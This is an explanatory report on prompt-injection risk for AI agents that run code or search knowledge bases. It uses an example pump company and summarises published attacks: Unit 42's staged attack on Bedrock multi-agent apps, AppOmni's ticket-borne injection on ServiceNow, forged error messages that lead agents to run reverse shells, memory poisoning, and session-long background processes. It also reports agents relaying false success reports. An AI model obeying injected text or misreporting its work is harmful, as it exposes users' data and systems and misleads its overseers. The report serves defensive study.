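# Code interpretation and knowledge bases as privileged capabilities of AI agents: prompt-injection risk and scoping

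## What are code interpretation and knowledge-base connections, and what is prompt injection?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. Organisations often connect agents to a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes and returns their output, so that an agent can add up a spreadsheet or draw a chart. They also often connect agents to a knowledge base, a searchable store of documents. When an agent searches it, the system copies the best-matching passages into the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. The agent can then answer from manuals, contracts and customer records that were not in its training data.

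Some of the text that such an agent reads comes from outside the organisation, such as customers' tickets and strangers' web pages and e-mails. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. If the model can also run code or search restricted files, the attacker may be able to use those abilities without an account on the systems behind them.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent of it, a developer adds a program that checks the model's output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool, and puts the result back into the context. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as

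aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

Here f is the model, p is the user's request, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is a memory that persists across sessions and includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The action aₜ is either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user. The tilde means the model samples the action, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The tool's result, which Siu and colleagues call the observation, is added to the record before the next turn. Their example is a cooking assistant that searches a recipe database, asks the user to pick a dish, checks the pantry and orders the missing ingredients.

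Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs the same loop. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Agents works*, the model first writes a rationale for its next step, then predicts which action to invoke or which knowledge base to query. The service carries out that step and adds the observation to the prompt, which the model reads before choosing again. The loop stops when the agent has a final answer or needs more information from the user. By then, a single prompt contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and every observation.

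Bedrock is a convenient concrete case because security researchers have published attacks on applications that run on it. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a study from the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists four capabilities that a developer can add to a Bedrock agent:

- action groups, which define the tool and API calls the agent may make
- knowledge bases
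- memory, which keeps context from one session to the next
- code interpretation

AWS stopped accepting new customers for Amazon Bedrock Agents on July 30, 2026 and renamed it Agents Classic, though existing customers can still use it. Its successor is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* has a migration table that lists an AgentCore counterpart for each capability. For instance, action groups become tools behind a gateway, and the code interpreter becomes a separate AgentCore tool. OpenAI sells close equivalents. Its code interpreter lets a model write and run Python, and its file search tool lets a model search a knowledge base of uploaded files. The model decides whether to search, and the developer doesn't have to write code to carry out the search.

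### Several agents, and an example company

Developers often divide a job among several agents. A supervisor agent splits a request into parts and assigns them to collaborators, which are specialised agents with their own tools. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of a mortgage assistant in which one collaborator handles existing mortgages, another new applications, and a third general questions. Every agent, including the supervisor, can have its own action groups and knowledge bases.

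Bedrock offers two arrangements. In supervisor mode, every request goes to the supervisor, which breaks it up, delegates the parts, collects the replies and decides whether more work is needed. The supervisor delegates by calling a tool that sends messages, and each collaborator's reply comes back as another observation. In supervisor with routing mode, a lightweight router first classifies each request. It sends simple requests to the best-matching collaborator, which answers the user without involving the supervisor, and sends complex or ambiguous ones to the supervisor. Unit 42 explains that routing reduces the delay on simple questions. In AgentCore's ready-made harness, a developer can still build the supervisor pattern by making one agent available to another as a tool, but AWS acknowledges that routing "is not straightforward today", and full collaboration there requires custom code.

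Consider a company that sells and repairs pumps. Staff in any department can type requests to its supervisor agent, which has four collaborators:

| Agent | What it can do | Where the text it reads comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Searches product manuals and customer tickets | The company's technical writers, and any customer who files a ticket |
| Finance agent | Searches invoices that only finance staff may open | The company's billing records, and the supervisor's messages |
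| Analysis agent | Writes and runs programs in a code interpreter | Files and figures that the supervisor passes on |
| Mail agent | Sends e-mail to addresses outside the company | Drafts and addresses that the supervisor passes on |

Suppose a customer complains of a double charge, and a service clerk asks the supervisor agent to check it and reply. The supervisor gets the ticket from the support agent and the customer's invoices from the finance agent, has the analysis agent compare the amounts, and gives the mail agent a message to send. The clerk could not have opened those invoices herself, and the company built the system so that she would not need to. An attacker would like to use the system to get the same indirect access.

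### One call to a code interpreter

The analysis agent's part in that request runs roughly as follows, with the details from OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*:

1. The supervisor's message reaches the analysis agent with a file of invoice lines attached. The service copies the file into a container, an isolated virtual machine in which the code will run.
2. The model writes a short Python program that reads the file, groups the lines by order number and prints any order that appears twice. The program is ordinary model output, and it travels as the argument of a tool call.
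3. The service runs the program in the container.
4. Whatever the program prints goes back into the model's context, and so does any error message. Files that the program creates, such as a chart, stay in the container for download.
5. If the program failed, the model can rewrite it and run it again until it succeeds.

No one has to read the program between steps 2 and 3. The container also keeps its contents between calls, so a later program can open what an earlier one left behind. In automatic mode, OpenAI reuses a container that is still active and discards its data only after 20 minutes without use.

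The typical jobs are modest. AWS's *Generate, run, and test code for your application by enabling code interpretation* gives the examples of calculating whether the transactions in a file made a profit and converting dates to a standard format, and states a limit of five attached files totaling 10 MB. For the successor tool, which is built for heavier work, AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* lists support for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, internet access, files of up to 5 GB from Amazon's S3 storage service, and runs of 15 minutes by default that a developer can extend to eight hours. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials running code can reach. How strict those limits are depends on the product and its settings.

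### One search of a knowledge base

AWS's *Turning data into a knowledge base* describes ingestion, the process that makes documents searchable. The service connects to a document source, such as S3, SharePoint, Confluence, Google Drive or a web crawler, then extracts the text and splits each document into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The service stores the vectors in an index that records which document each chunk came from. When a source document changes, the service must ingest the change before searches can find the new text.

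A search repeats part of this work on the question. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work* describes the sequence: the embedding model converts the query to a vector, the index returns the chunks whose vectors lie closest to it, and the service adds their text to the prompt that the model will read. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

where q is the query's vector and d the chunk's. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little to do with each other.

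OpenAI's *Retrieval* illustrates the ranking with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence stating that the first lunar landing occurred in July 1969 has no keyword overlap with the query but scores 65% on cosine similarity, which compares meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the highest keyword overlap of the examples, 40%, but a cosine similarity of only 28%. Ranking by meaning is why an agent can find the right page of a pump manual when the customer uses none of the manual's words.

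The amount of text each search returns depends on settings. By default, AWS splits documents into chunks of about 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and, according to AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*, returns up to five chunks per search. One search can therefore add about 1,500 tokens to the context. OpenAI uses chunks of 800 tokens, each overlapping the next by 400, and returns up to ten, for a maximum of 8,000 tokens. A complete customer ticket fits easily within either limit.

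The similarity score measures only closeness of meaning. It does not depend on who wrote the passage or whether the person asking is allowed to read it. A developer who wants to limit results by author or access rights has to add those limits, for example with OpenAI's filters, which can restrict a search to files with particular attributes. In the pump company's support store, a ticket written by an outsider can take a place in the results that would otherwise go to a manual. Security researchers call planting harmful text in such a store "document poisoning."

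### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it sits in content that the agent reads, such as a ticket, a web page or the output of another tool. For example, an employee attempts a direct injection by typing a request worded to make the supervisor ignore its standing instructions. A customer attempts an indirect injection by hiding instructions for the agent in a ticket, and the employee whose question brings up that ticket may never see them.

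Defining when an instruction becomes an injection is harder. Several benchmarks adopted an earlier definition that counts any data containing a prompt as an injection. Siu and colleagues object that this includes legitimate cases, since the same command to delete a file can be routine cleaning or sabotage, depending on who gave it and what the user wanted. On their account, an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and its action does not serve the user's task. A direct injection occurs when an authorised user's input conflicts with the objective set by higher-ranking instructions, such as the system prompt. The pump company needs this distinction because almost every ticket contains a request, and a support agent that treated each one as an attack would be useless.

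Language models do not reliably follow the developer's instructions and treat everything else as information, because the instructions, tool descriptions, user's message and retrieved passages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and it computes its next output from the whole sequence. Providers insert markers that show where each part begins, and they train models to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the model's response to them is learned in training, so unusual wording or context can disrupt it. Standard language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, which solved a similar problem in databases. With these queries, the database software fixes the structure of the command first and then treats whatever the user typed as a value, so no wording can turn that value into a command.

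An outside program also can't easily determine afterwards which text the model obeyed. Siu and colleagues define an ideal function that would identify the inputs whose instructions led to a given action, but they point out that a real system has to infer this from the workings of a neural network. Unit 42 concludes that any agent that processes untrusted text "remains potentially vulnerable". Models differ a great deal in how often they fail, but caution is warranted because nobody can predict from a model's design alone which wording of an attack will succeed.

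### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A privilege is permission to do something with a resource, such as read a file or open a network connection. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Unit 42 applies the principle to AI agents by advising developers to give each agent only the tools essential to its role.

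The pump company's division of labour partly follows this advice. The support agent cannot open invoices, and the finance agent cannot send mail. But each agent has at least one privileged capability, meaning one that can read, change or send something that whoever made the request, or wrote the text behind it, has no right to access directly. For example, neither the clerk nor the customer who wrote the ticket has the right to open the invoices.

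Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a program can be led to misuse its permissions. A company had a compiler, a program that translates source code, which collected statistics about its own use. The operators let it save them in a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, and nobody had broken into anything. The compiler was acting with both its own permissions and the user's, and it had no way to specify which it was using when it opened the file.

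A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it for someone who lacks it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies the term to agents whose surrounding software accepts a tool call because the tool exists and the arguments have the right format. If a payment tool accepts any well-formed account number, whoever influences the model's text chooses the account. An attacker can do this through a support ticket, a retrieved document or a message from another agent, without controlling the code.

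The pump company's finance agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. If a stranger's ticket influences the supervisor's message to the finance agent, the agent searches the invoices with its own permission, so the invoice store allows the search. The agent is more exposed than the compiler, because Hardy's user could supply only a file name, whereas text in a model's context can affect which tool the agent calls and every argument it passes. Least privilege limits the harm but doesn't remove the confused-deputy problem, because the compiler needed to write in that directory and the finance agent needs to read invoices to do their work.

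## How does an attacker's text reach the agent that holds the capability?

An attacker's text can enter a group of agents through a user's request to the supervisor or through content that an agent reads while it works. It can then spread through the messages that agents send each other. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 14 attack variants under similar headings. Messages between agents matter because the agent that reads untrusted text often has no dangerous tools, so the attacker has to get instructions from that agent to one that has them.

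### The routes through the pump company

Suppose the supervisor agent's standing instructions limit invoice searches to open complaints, and a warehouse worker wants to know what a particular customer pays. He can't open invoices himself, but he can message the supervisor agent. If his wording gets that agent to disregard the limit, the agent will get the invoices from the finance agent and give him the figures. He needs only an employee's account, and because he sees every answer, he can adjust his wording and try again.

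A customer has no account, but he can hide instructions in a ticket. The instructions have no effect until an employee's question leads the support agent to retrieve the ticket. The customer doesn't know when this will happen or which agents the company has, and he learns whether his instructions worked only if a result reaches him, for example through the mail agent.

The support agent cannot expose an invoice by itself, but the supervisor reads its reply before choosing the next action. If the reply repeats the customer's instructions, the supervisor may follow them by requesting invoices from the finance agent and passing them to the mail agent. Checking the sender of the finance request would reveal only the supervisor, even though an untrusted customer's ticket prompted it.

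The customer doesn't need access to the channels between agents for any of this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) draws the same conclusion from three studies of attacks that spread between agents. In all three, the compromised agent passed on the attacker's text through its normal means of communication.

### A user who writes to the supervisor

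Unit 42 published its test of Bedrock multi-agent applications on April 3, 2026. The researchers attacked the Energy-Efficiency Management System, a demonstration application that AWS offers as a workshop. It has a supervisor agent and three collaborator agents, which forecast energy consumption, advise on solar panels and plan for peak loads. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who was a legitimate user with access to the application's chat window. The application used Bedrock's default prompt templates. The researchers did not enable Bedrock's guardrails, which filter inputs and outputs, or its pre-processing stage, which classifies a request before the agents handle it.

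The attack had four stages:

1. Operating mode. The researchers worked out whether the application ran in supervisor mode or in supervisor with routing mode, because a request takes a different path in each. The default templates for the router and the supervisor contain different elements, so a single test message produced a different reply depending on which of them had processed it.
2. Discovery of collaborators. The supervisor's template forbids it to disclose its tools or the names of other agents. The researchers asked for general descriptions of what the system could do, and got enough detail to infer each collaborator's job. Their request was too broad for any one collaborator, so even a router would pass it to the supervisor.
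3. Delivery. In supervisor mode, the message identified the target by its job and asked the supervisor to pass the contents on unchanged. In routing mode, the message only had to resemble a question in the target's field.
4. Exploitation. The target agent acted on the contents.

Unit 42 got the solar panel agent to paraphrase its own instructions, including its operating rules, and the peak load agent to disclose its tool schemas, which describe each tool's purpose, required inputs and output. The solar panel agent also filed a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and free credits. It was supposed to use its ticket tool only for solar panel problems it could not resolve automatically, but the tool's log contains a call with exactly the contents the attacker supplied. A real company's losses from such tickets would depend on whether someone reviews them before paying.

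The disclosures make further attacks easier. An employee of the pump company who learned that a finance agent exists, and which inputs its search tool takes, could write a much more precise request than one who had to guess. The refund ticket also shows why dividing work among agents is weak protection against someone who can write to the supervisor, since the supervisor's job is to pass requests to whichever agent can carry them out.

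Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and turning on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all the attacks. It published worked examples without success rates, so its test shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed.

Unit 42's three examples also did not exploit code interpretation. doitintl's *Energy Efficiency Management System*, a copy of an earlier version of the workshop, lists code interpretation among the forecasting agent's abilities, but the examples targeted the other two collaborators. The delivery stage did not depend on anything specific to solar panels or peak loads, so a message could probably reach the forecasting agent in the same way. The test did not address whether that agent would then have run harmful code.

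### Content that an agent reads

An attacker's text can realistically reach the agent through a customer's ticket. The security company AppOmni demonstrated this on Now Assist, a set of AI agents that ServiceNow sells as part of its business software. Aaron Costello, who led the research, set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user with few rights, who could file tickets but not read other people's.

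That user filed a ticket with instructions in its description field. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the agent could not carry them out alone, so it recruited the record-keeping agent. The second agent opened a ticket that the user was not allowed to see and copied its contents into his own ticket, where he could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to e-mail the contents of records to an outside address.

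The administrator's rights made this possible. Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the interaction, and the access rules could not take into account who wrote the text the agent was following. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Three default settings also helped the attacker: the language model supported discovering other agents, the platform grouped agents on the same channel into one team, and it made each of them discoverable. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but a result of the default configuration. AppOmni gives no success rate and sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but the case is valuable because it involves a commercial product with its protection turned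 on and an attacker with far fewer rights than the victim.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) measured how often a similar attack works. Their system had a supervisor, an agent that queried a database of employees, and an agent that sent e-mail. The database had a public table and a private one that held social security numbers. The database agent could reach the private table only for users with the right privileges, so an attacker without them could not get the numbers by sending the system requests.

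The attacker planted text in a field of the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, the database agent read the planted text and fetched the private numbers. Its reply led the supervisor to have the e-mail agent send the numbers to the attacker. Each agent used a permission it legitimately had.

Success rates varied widely between models. Attacks on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on average once in every 4 to 9 questions, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its structure. For GPT-4.1, the average was once in every 17 to 56 questions. No attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in this setup, although attacks occasionally did in a variant that asked it to copy the numbers into the public table. Naik and colleagues calculate that even one success in 500 questions could expose the data of a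 100-person company within five days.

They also combined Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model they tested, with GPT-4.1 mini, the most vulnerable. When Claude was the supervisor and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instructions in its reply, which hid signs of an attack that Claude might have recognised. Using the most resistant model as the supervisor is therefore not enough to protect the whole system, because that model may never see the attacker's original wording.

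### A false status report

A paraphrase hides the attacker's intention by accident, but an attacker can also write text that a supervisor will mistake for a report on the work itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) explains this mistake by distinguishing between the data and the metadata that agents exchange. Data is the content an agent produces, such as the text of a file. Metadata is the information that coordinates the work, such as a status report, an error message or a progress update.

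A supervisor needs metadata to decide what to do next. If the agent that reads files reports that a file is locked, a capable supervisor looks for another way to open it. Operating systems normally return an error code separately from a file's contents, so the author of the file cannot forge one by writing in it. Agents usually reply in ordinary text, however, and the contents of a file can look exactly like an error message about the file. Their basic example runs as follows:

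1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and the supervisor gives the job to a file-reading agent.
2. The file's text imitates an access error and falsely claims that the file has to be run as a program before anyone can view it.
3. The file-reading agent returns this text to the supervisor as the outcome of its work.
4. The supervisor takes the report as true and tells a code-executing agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's program.

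The supervisor is trying to complete the user's task throughout, and its ability to recover from errors is what the attack exploits. Triedman and colleagues describe a run formally as a trace of the agents' actions, in which each output helps to determine the next action. In simplified notation, an attack has the form

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aᵣ(d′) → attack trace

where Aᵣ is the agent that reads the attacker's document d′. The actions before it are ordinary ones, and those after it follow the attacker's plan. The attacker controls only the document. In the pump company, the document could be a diagnostic file that a customer attaches to a ticket, and the analysis agent would be the one to run it.

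Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building groups of agents. The attacker's program was a reverse shell, which connects to the attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a malicious web page, which led it to download and run a file. The average success rate across models ranged from 45% with MetaGPT to 64% with one of AutoGen's three arrangements.

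The attack succeeded in every trial when the agents used GPT-4o mini in AutoGen's round-robin arrangement, where they act in a fixed order. No supervisor picks the next agent, so the false report only had to be in the shared history when the code-executing agent's turn came.

The published averages are rough, because some do not match the plain means of the per-model rates. The paper gives 58% for the round-robin arrangement, but the rates for the four models average 76.5%. The results depended heavily on how the attack arrived. AutoGen's average fell to about 20% when one web page contained both the false error and the program. MetaGPT's fell from 45% to 3% when the attack came from a file already on the user's computer.

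The same models were often much safer when a user directly asked them to run the malicious program. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never ran the program. Three previously published templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. Yet GPT-4o ran the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of the web page trials, depending on the framework. A model that resists familiar attacks as a single agent can therefore still fail in a group of agents.

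In the logs of several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the supervisor, which then ordered it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code-executing agent ran it. The agents that recognised the danger in these runs could not stop the others.

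*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) suggests that a model may trust another agent more than it trusts a person or a web page. In its experiment, every model tested ran a malicious command when another agent requested it.

Triedman and colleagues treat control-flow hijacking, their name for redirecting the sequence of agents, as distinct from indirect prompt injection. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* calls it a variant of prompt injection, which fits the definition used here. The near-zero rate for ordinary injection applies to the three templates that Triedman's team tried, and better ones might have done more damage. The team's results still show that testing each agent in isolation can miss an attack on the group.

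### Tests with newer models

The 45–64% figures come from early-2025 frameworks running GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, so they are a poor guide to how often the attack would work today. The closest follow-up examined whether newer models still relay a false remedy but did not test code execution.

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) gave the same browsing tasks and tools to a single agent and to a team of seven agents, both built with CrewAI. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and 5.4, the latest models available to them. In one scenario, the user asks the system to buy a product and, if anything goes wrong, to find and apply fixes from support forums.

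The shop's checkout page then returns an error. An attacker's forum post recommends saving the browser's session data to a file and uploading it to a checking service, which the attacker runs. The data includes the tokens that prove the user is logged in. In the team, a research agent reads the post and passes the suggested fix to a file-handling agent, which uploads the file. Each rate below comes from 36 trials, a third of them with added security instructions and a third with an extra planning step.

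| Model | Single agent leaked the session data | Team leaked the session data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

Malla and Siby attribute the higher rates for teams to lost context. The file-handling agent had saved the session data itself, but by the time the research agent asked for the upload, it no longer had the information that the file was sensitive, so the request looked like a routine task from another agent. A single agent had the forum post, the file and the destination in one context, which usually allowed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recognise the attack.

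The result for GPT-5.2 is in the opposite direction, but it is not very reassuring. In 22 of the 26 failed attacks on teams that ran GPT models, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, a mistake that would also have stopped a legitimate task.

In a second scenario, an e-mail led the system to a fake login page. Only the credential manager agent could access the user's saved passwords, and it entered them when the shopping agent requested it. Three of the four models disclosed the passwords in more than 90% of trials, both alone and in a team. GPT-5.4 did so in 11% of trials as a single agent and in 69% as a team. Restricting access to one agent did not protect the passwords, because that agent relied on the shopping agent's assessment of the page.

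An outsider can also use web content to learn about the agents, as Unit 42's attacker did through the chat window. In a third scenario, a web page asked the visiting agent to register its role, and a second page used the answer to send a task back to that agent. With three of the models, the resulting loop of requests crashed the run in 50% to 83% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the crash in every trial, but without extra security instructions it disclosed its role every time.

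These rates come from a simulated web and from tasks that encouraged the agents to follow a link or apply a stranger's advice, so they do not predict how often an ordinary request would go wrong. They suggest that messages between agents are still unsafe with newer models, and that the effect of adding agents depends on the model.

### Attacks that arrive by a detour

An attack on a group of agents usually stops if its result goes somewhere that no agent reads. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) tested a method for spreading an attack through two widely used open-source applications, one for financial trading and one for research. The method succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. Two of the three failures occurred because the corrupted text went into an output file that the running system did not reopen. The attack could resume if a person or an agent used the file later.

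Trail of Bits, a security company, built a set of demonstrations on Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework in which agents can hand work to each other directly. The set includes several ways for text to return to a system after a delay. The basic demonstration repeats the attack that Triedman and colleagues described, except that the web-browsing agent delegates to the code-executing agent without going back through the supervisor. A check that only the supervisor performs would miss this handover. The company reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show which paths exist but not how reliable they are.

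Memory is one of these paths. The browsing agent in another demonstration can store the user's preferences. A malicious page leads it to store a false preference for sending any code it finds on a web page to the code-executing agent without asking the user. This does no harm until the user has the agent visit a different page that contains code, which the agent then passes on. Someone who investigated the second page would not find the instruction that caused the agent to do this. If the pump company's support agent had such a memory, one customer's ticket could change how it treated every later ticket.

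A related demonstration uses the same false preference to leak data. Between the two malicious pages, the browsing agent opens a page of medical records, which stay in its context. The second malicious page contains an unfinished program, which the agent completes with details from the records and passes to the code-executing agent. That agent never had access to the medical records page, but it sends the details out when it runs the program.

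Agents can also produce the content that later misleads them. In Trail of Bits' example of a cycle, the code-executing agent can create web pages and the browsing agent can visit them. An initial page leads the code-executing agent to publish a second page, which plants the false preference when the browsing agent reads it. The pump company would create a similar cycle if it saved the analysis agent's reports in the store that the support agent searches. A report containing a stranger's instructions would then look like an internal document.

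The attacker's text may come from a tool that the developer adds. Trail of Bits gave the browsing agent a tool that appeared to make search results safe to read. When the tool processed certain content, it inserted malicious instructions into its output. The agent used the tool automatically because the tool's name suggested it was a precaution.

A user can also pass an attacker's text to the agent. The part of a web address after the # sign normally points to a place on a page, but Trail of Bits used it to hold instructions. A user who pastes such an address into a request includes those instructions, and may not have looked at them. In one demonstration, a security check used a model to inspect text from the web, but it missed the attack because its designers had assumed that malicious text would come only from web pages.

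## What can a manipulated agent do with a code interpreter that a fixed tool would not allow?

Once an attacker's text reaches an agent, the harm it can cause depends on the agent's tools. A fixed tool performs one operation that a developer wrote in advance, and the model supplies only the arguments. A code interpreter runs whatever program the model writes, so a manipulated agent can use it for anything the environment permits.

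### A refund tool and an interpreter

Suppose the pump company gives an agent a refund tool with three typed arguments, each accepting only one kind of value: an order number, an amount in cents and a reason from a list of five. If the company has 10,000 orders and the tool rejects amounts above $500, the agent can make 10,000 × 50,000 × 5 = 2.5 billion different calls, but every one is a refund on an existing order. If the tool also allows only one refund per order, the company can lose at most $5 million, and a developer can lower that limit with a single rule, such as never refunding more than the customer paid.

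An attacker can still do damage within such bounds. For example, Unit 42's attacker chose the contents of a fraudulent refund ticket, but no contents could have made the ticket tool read a file or contact another computer.

An interpreter also takes a typed argument, a string containing a program, but this type excludes almost nothing. There are about 10¹⁹⁷ strings of 100 keyboard characters. Most are not working programs, but nobody could list the ones that are, or what they do. A developer can list only what the environment contains, such as files, software libraries, network connections and credentials, and a program can combine these in ways the developer never considered. In the attack that Triedman and colleagues tested, a false error message could start the attacker's program only because an agent could execute arbitrary code.

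### Why inspecting the program is not enough

A company could have software inspect each program before it runs, but this has a limit. By Rice's theorem (1953), no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Sending an invoice outside the company is such a property, so no program can check for it perfectly. Someone could take any calculation and write a program that runs the calculation and then sends an invoice. That program sends the invoice only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect checker could also determine whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every calculation.

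The theorem does not rule out all checking. It assumes unlimited time and memory, whereas a real interpreter stops a program after a set time. A checker could run the program up to that limit and watch what it does, but it would need a sandbox to do so safely. It could also accept only programs it can verify, such as those that do arithmetic on one named file. It would then reject many harmless programs, and the interpreter would become more like a fixed tool.

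Checkers often look for suspicious code, such as calls to forbidden functions. *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026), a security benchmark for agents that run code, tested how well this works by expressing each attack as a general instruction, as a step-by-step description of a program, or as the program itself. Across all tests, the step-by-step descriptions succeeded most often, at 62.5%, compared with 55.6% for general instructions and 48.4% for code.

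One of their agents, OpenCodeInterpreter, scans programs for forbidden syntax. When the attacker typed the request directly, it rejected about 37.5% of requests that contained code but only 14.6% of those that described it. Ba and colleagues suspect that a model tends to copy code it is given, which the scan can recognise, but writes its own version when given a description.

A program with harmless code can also do harm because of the data it processes. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) asked an agent which doors a particular employee could open. A malicious tool returned another employee's passkey, and the agent put it into a database query. The query ran correctly but listed the doors that the other employee could open. Inspecting the code would not have revealed the problem, because the false value arrived only when the program ran.

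Limits set by the environment are more dependable, because a program can't open a file that isn't there or use a credential it can't obtain, however its author disguises the code.

### What the interpreter adds

A program can read every file available in its environment, including files the task doesn't require. Suppose the pump company's supervisor agent attaches a month of invoices because that is easier than extracting one customer's. The clerk's question concerns two lines, but a program written by a manipulated agent can read every invoice. A fixed tool that looked for duplicate charges on one account would return only those charges.

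Programs can also combine data sets. A list of service visits may be fairly harmless by itself, and so may a list of customer numbers with overdue bills, but joining them reveals which named customers are struggling to pay. The company might have approved access to each file without considering the combination.

The attacker rarely has to supply software for this. According to Anthropic, the code execution tool for its Claude models comes with programs for unpacking archives, searching text and querying databases. Claude can run shell commands there as well as Python. The tool runs in a container with no internet access, so Claude can't download more software, but the installed programs are enough to search and rearrange a company's files.

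Credentials let a program access more than the files in its container. A developer who creates an AgentCore interpreter chooses its execution role, the cloud identity that, according to AWS, defines which AWS resources the interpreter can access. If the role allows reading an entire storage area, the model effectively has a tool for reading that area, even if the developer only wanted it to draw charts.

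### Programs that use up resources

A program can also occupy a processor, fill memory or write to a disk until no space remains. By default, AWS limits an account to 25 simultaneous conversations that use code interpretation in Bedrock Agents. An attacker who kept enough of them busy could prevent other employees from using the service.

Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, tested whether models would run programs that consume a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Of the benchmark's 1,260 prompts, 60 state the demanding task openly and 1,200 present such a task as ordinary work, such as a test to calibrate a server. Chua sent the prompts to seven OpenAI and Google models with built-in interpreters, and GPT-4.1 classified each result as a refusal, a safer alternative, a question to the user, inadequate code, a completed task or a timeout.

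Refusals were rare, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini. Yet o4-mini also completed the most tasks (70.2%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash completed the fewest (16.4%). All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these results don't indicate how often current models would refuse.

The low refusal rates are also limited evidence of danger, because a task counted as completed if the model ran the demanding program successfully, whether or not it disrupted the service. Chua kept the prompts within the interpreters' normal limits, with memory capped at 1 to 2 GB. One prompt asks for a million data objects and a report of the memory they use, which an engineer might legitimately want to know.

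The timeouts are more informative because they show that the model ran the programs until the environment stopped them. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached a time limit in 65.1% of tests, and Chua attributes the high rates for Gemini models partly to Google's 30-second limit. Chua sent every prompt directly to a single model, so CIRCLE did not test indirect injection or groups of agents.

### Changes that last for the session

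A program can change the environment in which later programs run. It can alter a file that a later task will use, or start a background process that keeps running after the program has finished. The refund tool, by contrast, works the same way on the next call, although the refund may have lasting consequences.

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, published in 2025 by the security company Trend Micro, demonstrated an attack in ChatGPT's code environment. An injected instruction led ChatGPT to start a background process that watched the folder holding the user's files. Whenever a Word or Excel document appeared there, the process replaced its links with one the attacker had chosen. A user who uploaded a report for editing would get it back with the links altered.

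One injection could therefore affect every such document for the rest of the session, including those unrelated to the text that carried the attack. Ending the session stopped the process and reset the environment, but Park notes that a session could last several hours. ChatGPT's sandbox blocked internet access, but this did not prevent the attack because the user downloaded the altered document and might then send it to colleagues.

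The dated tests in the study took place in June and December 2024, and OpenAI may have changed the environment since. Park gives no success rate for the injection, so the demonstration shows what a background process could do but not how often an attacker could start one. Among other measures, he recommends disabling background processes or restricting them to specific operations.

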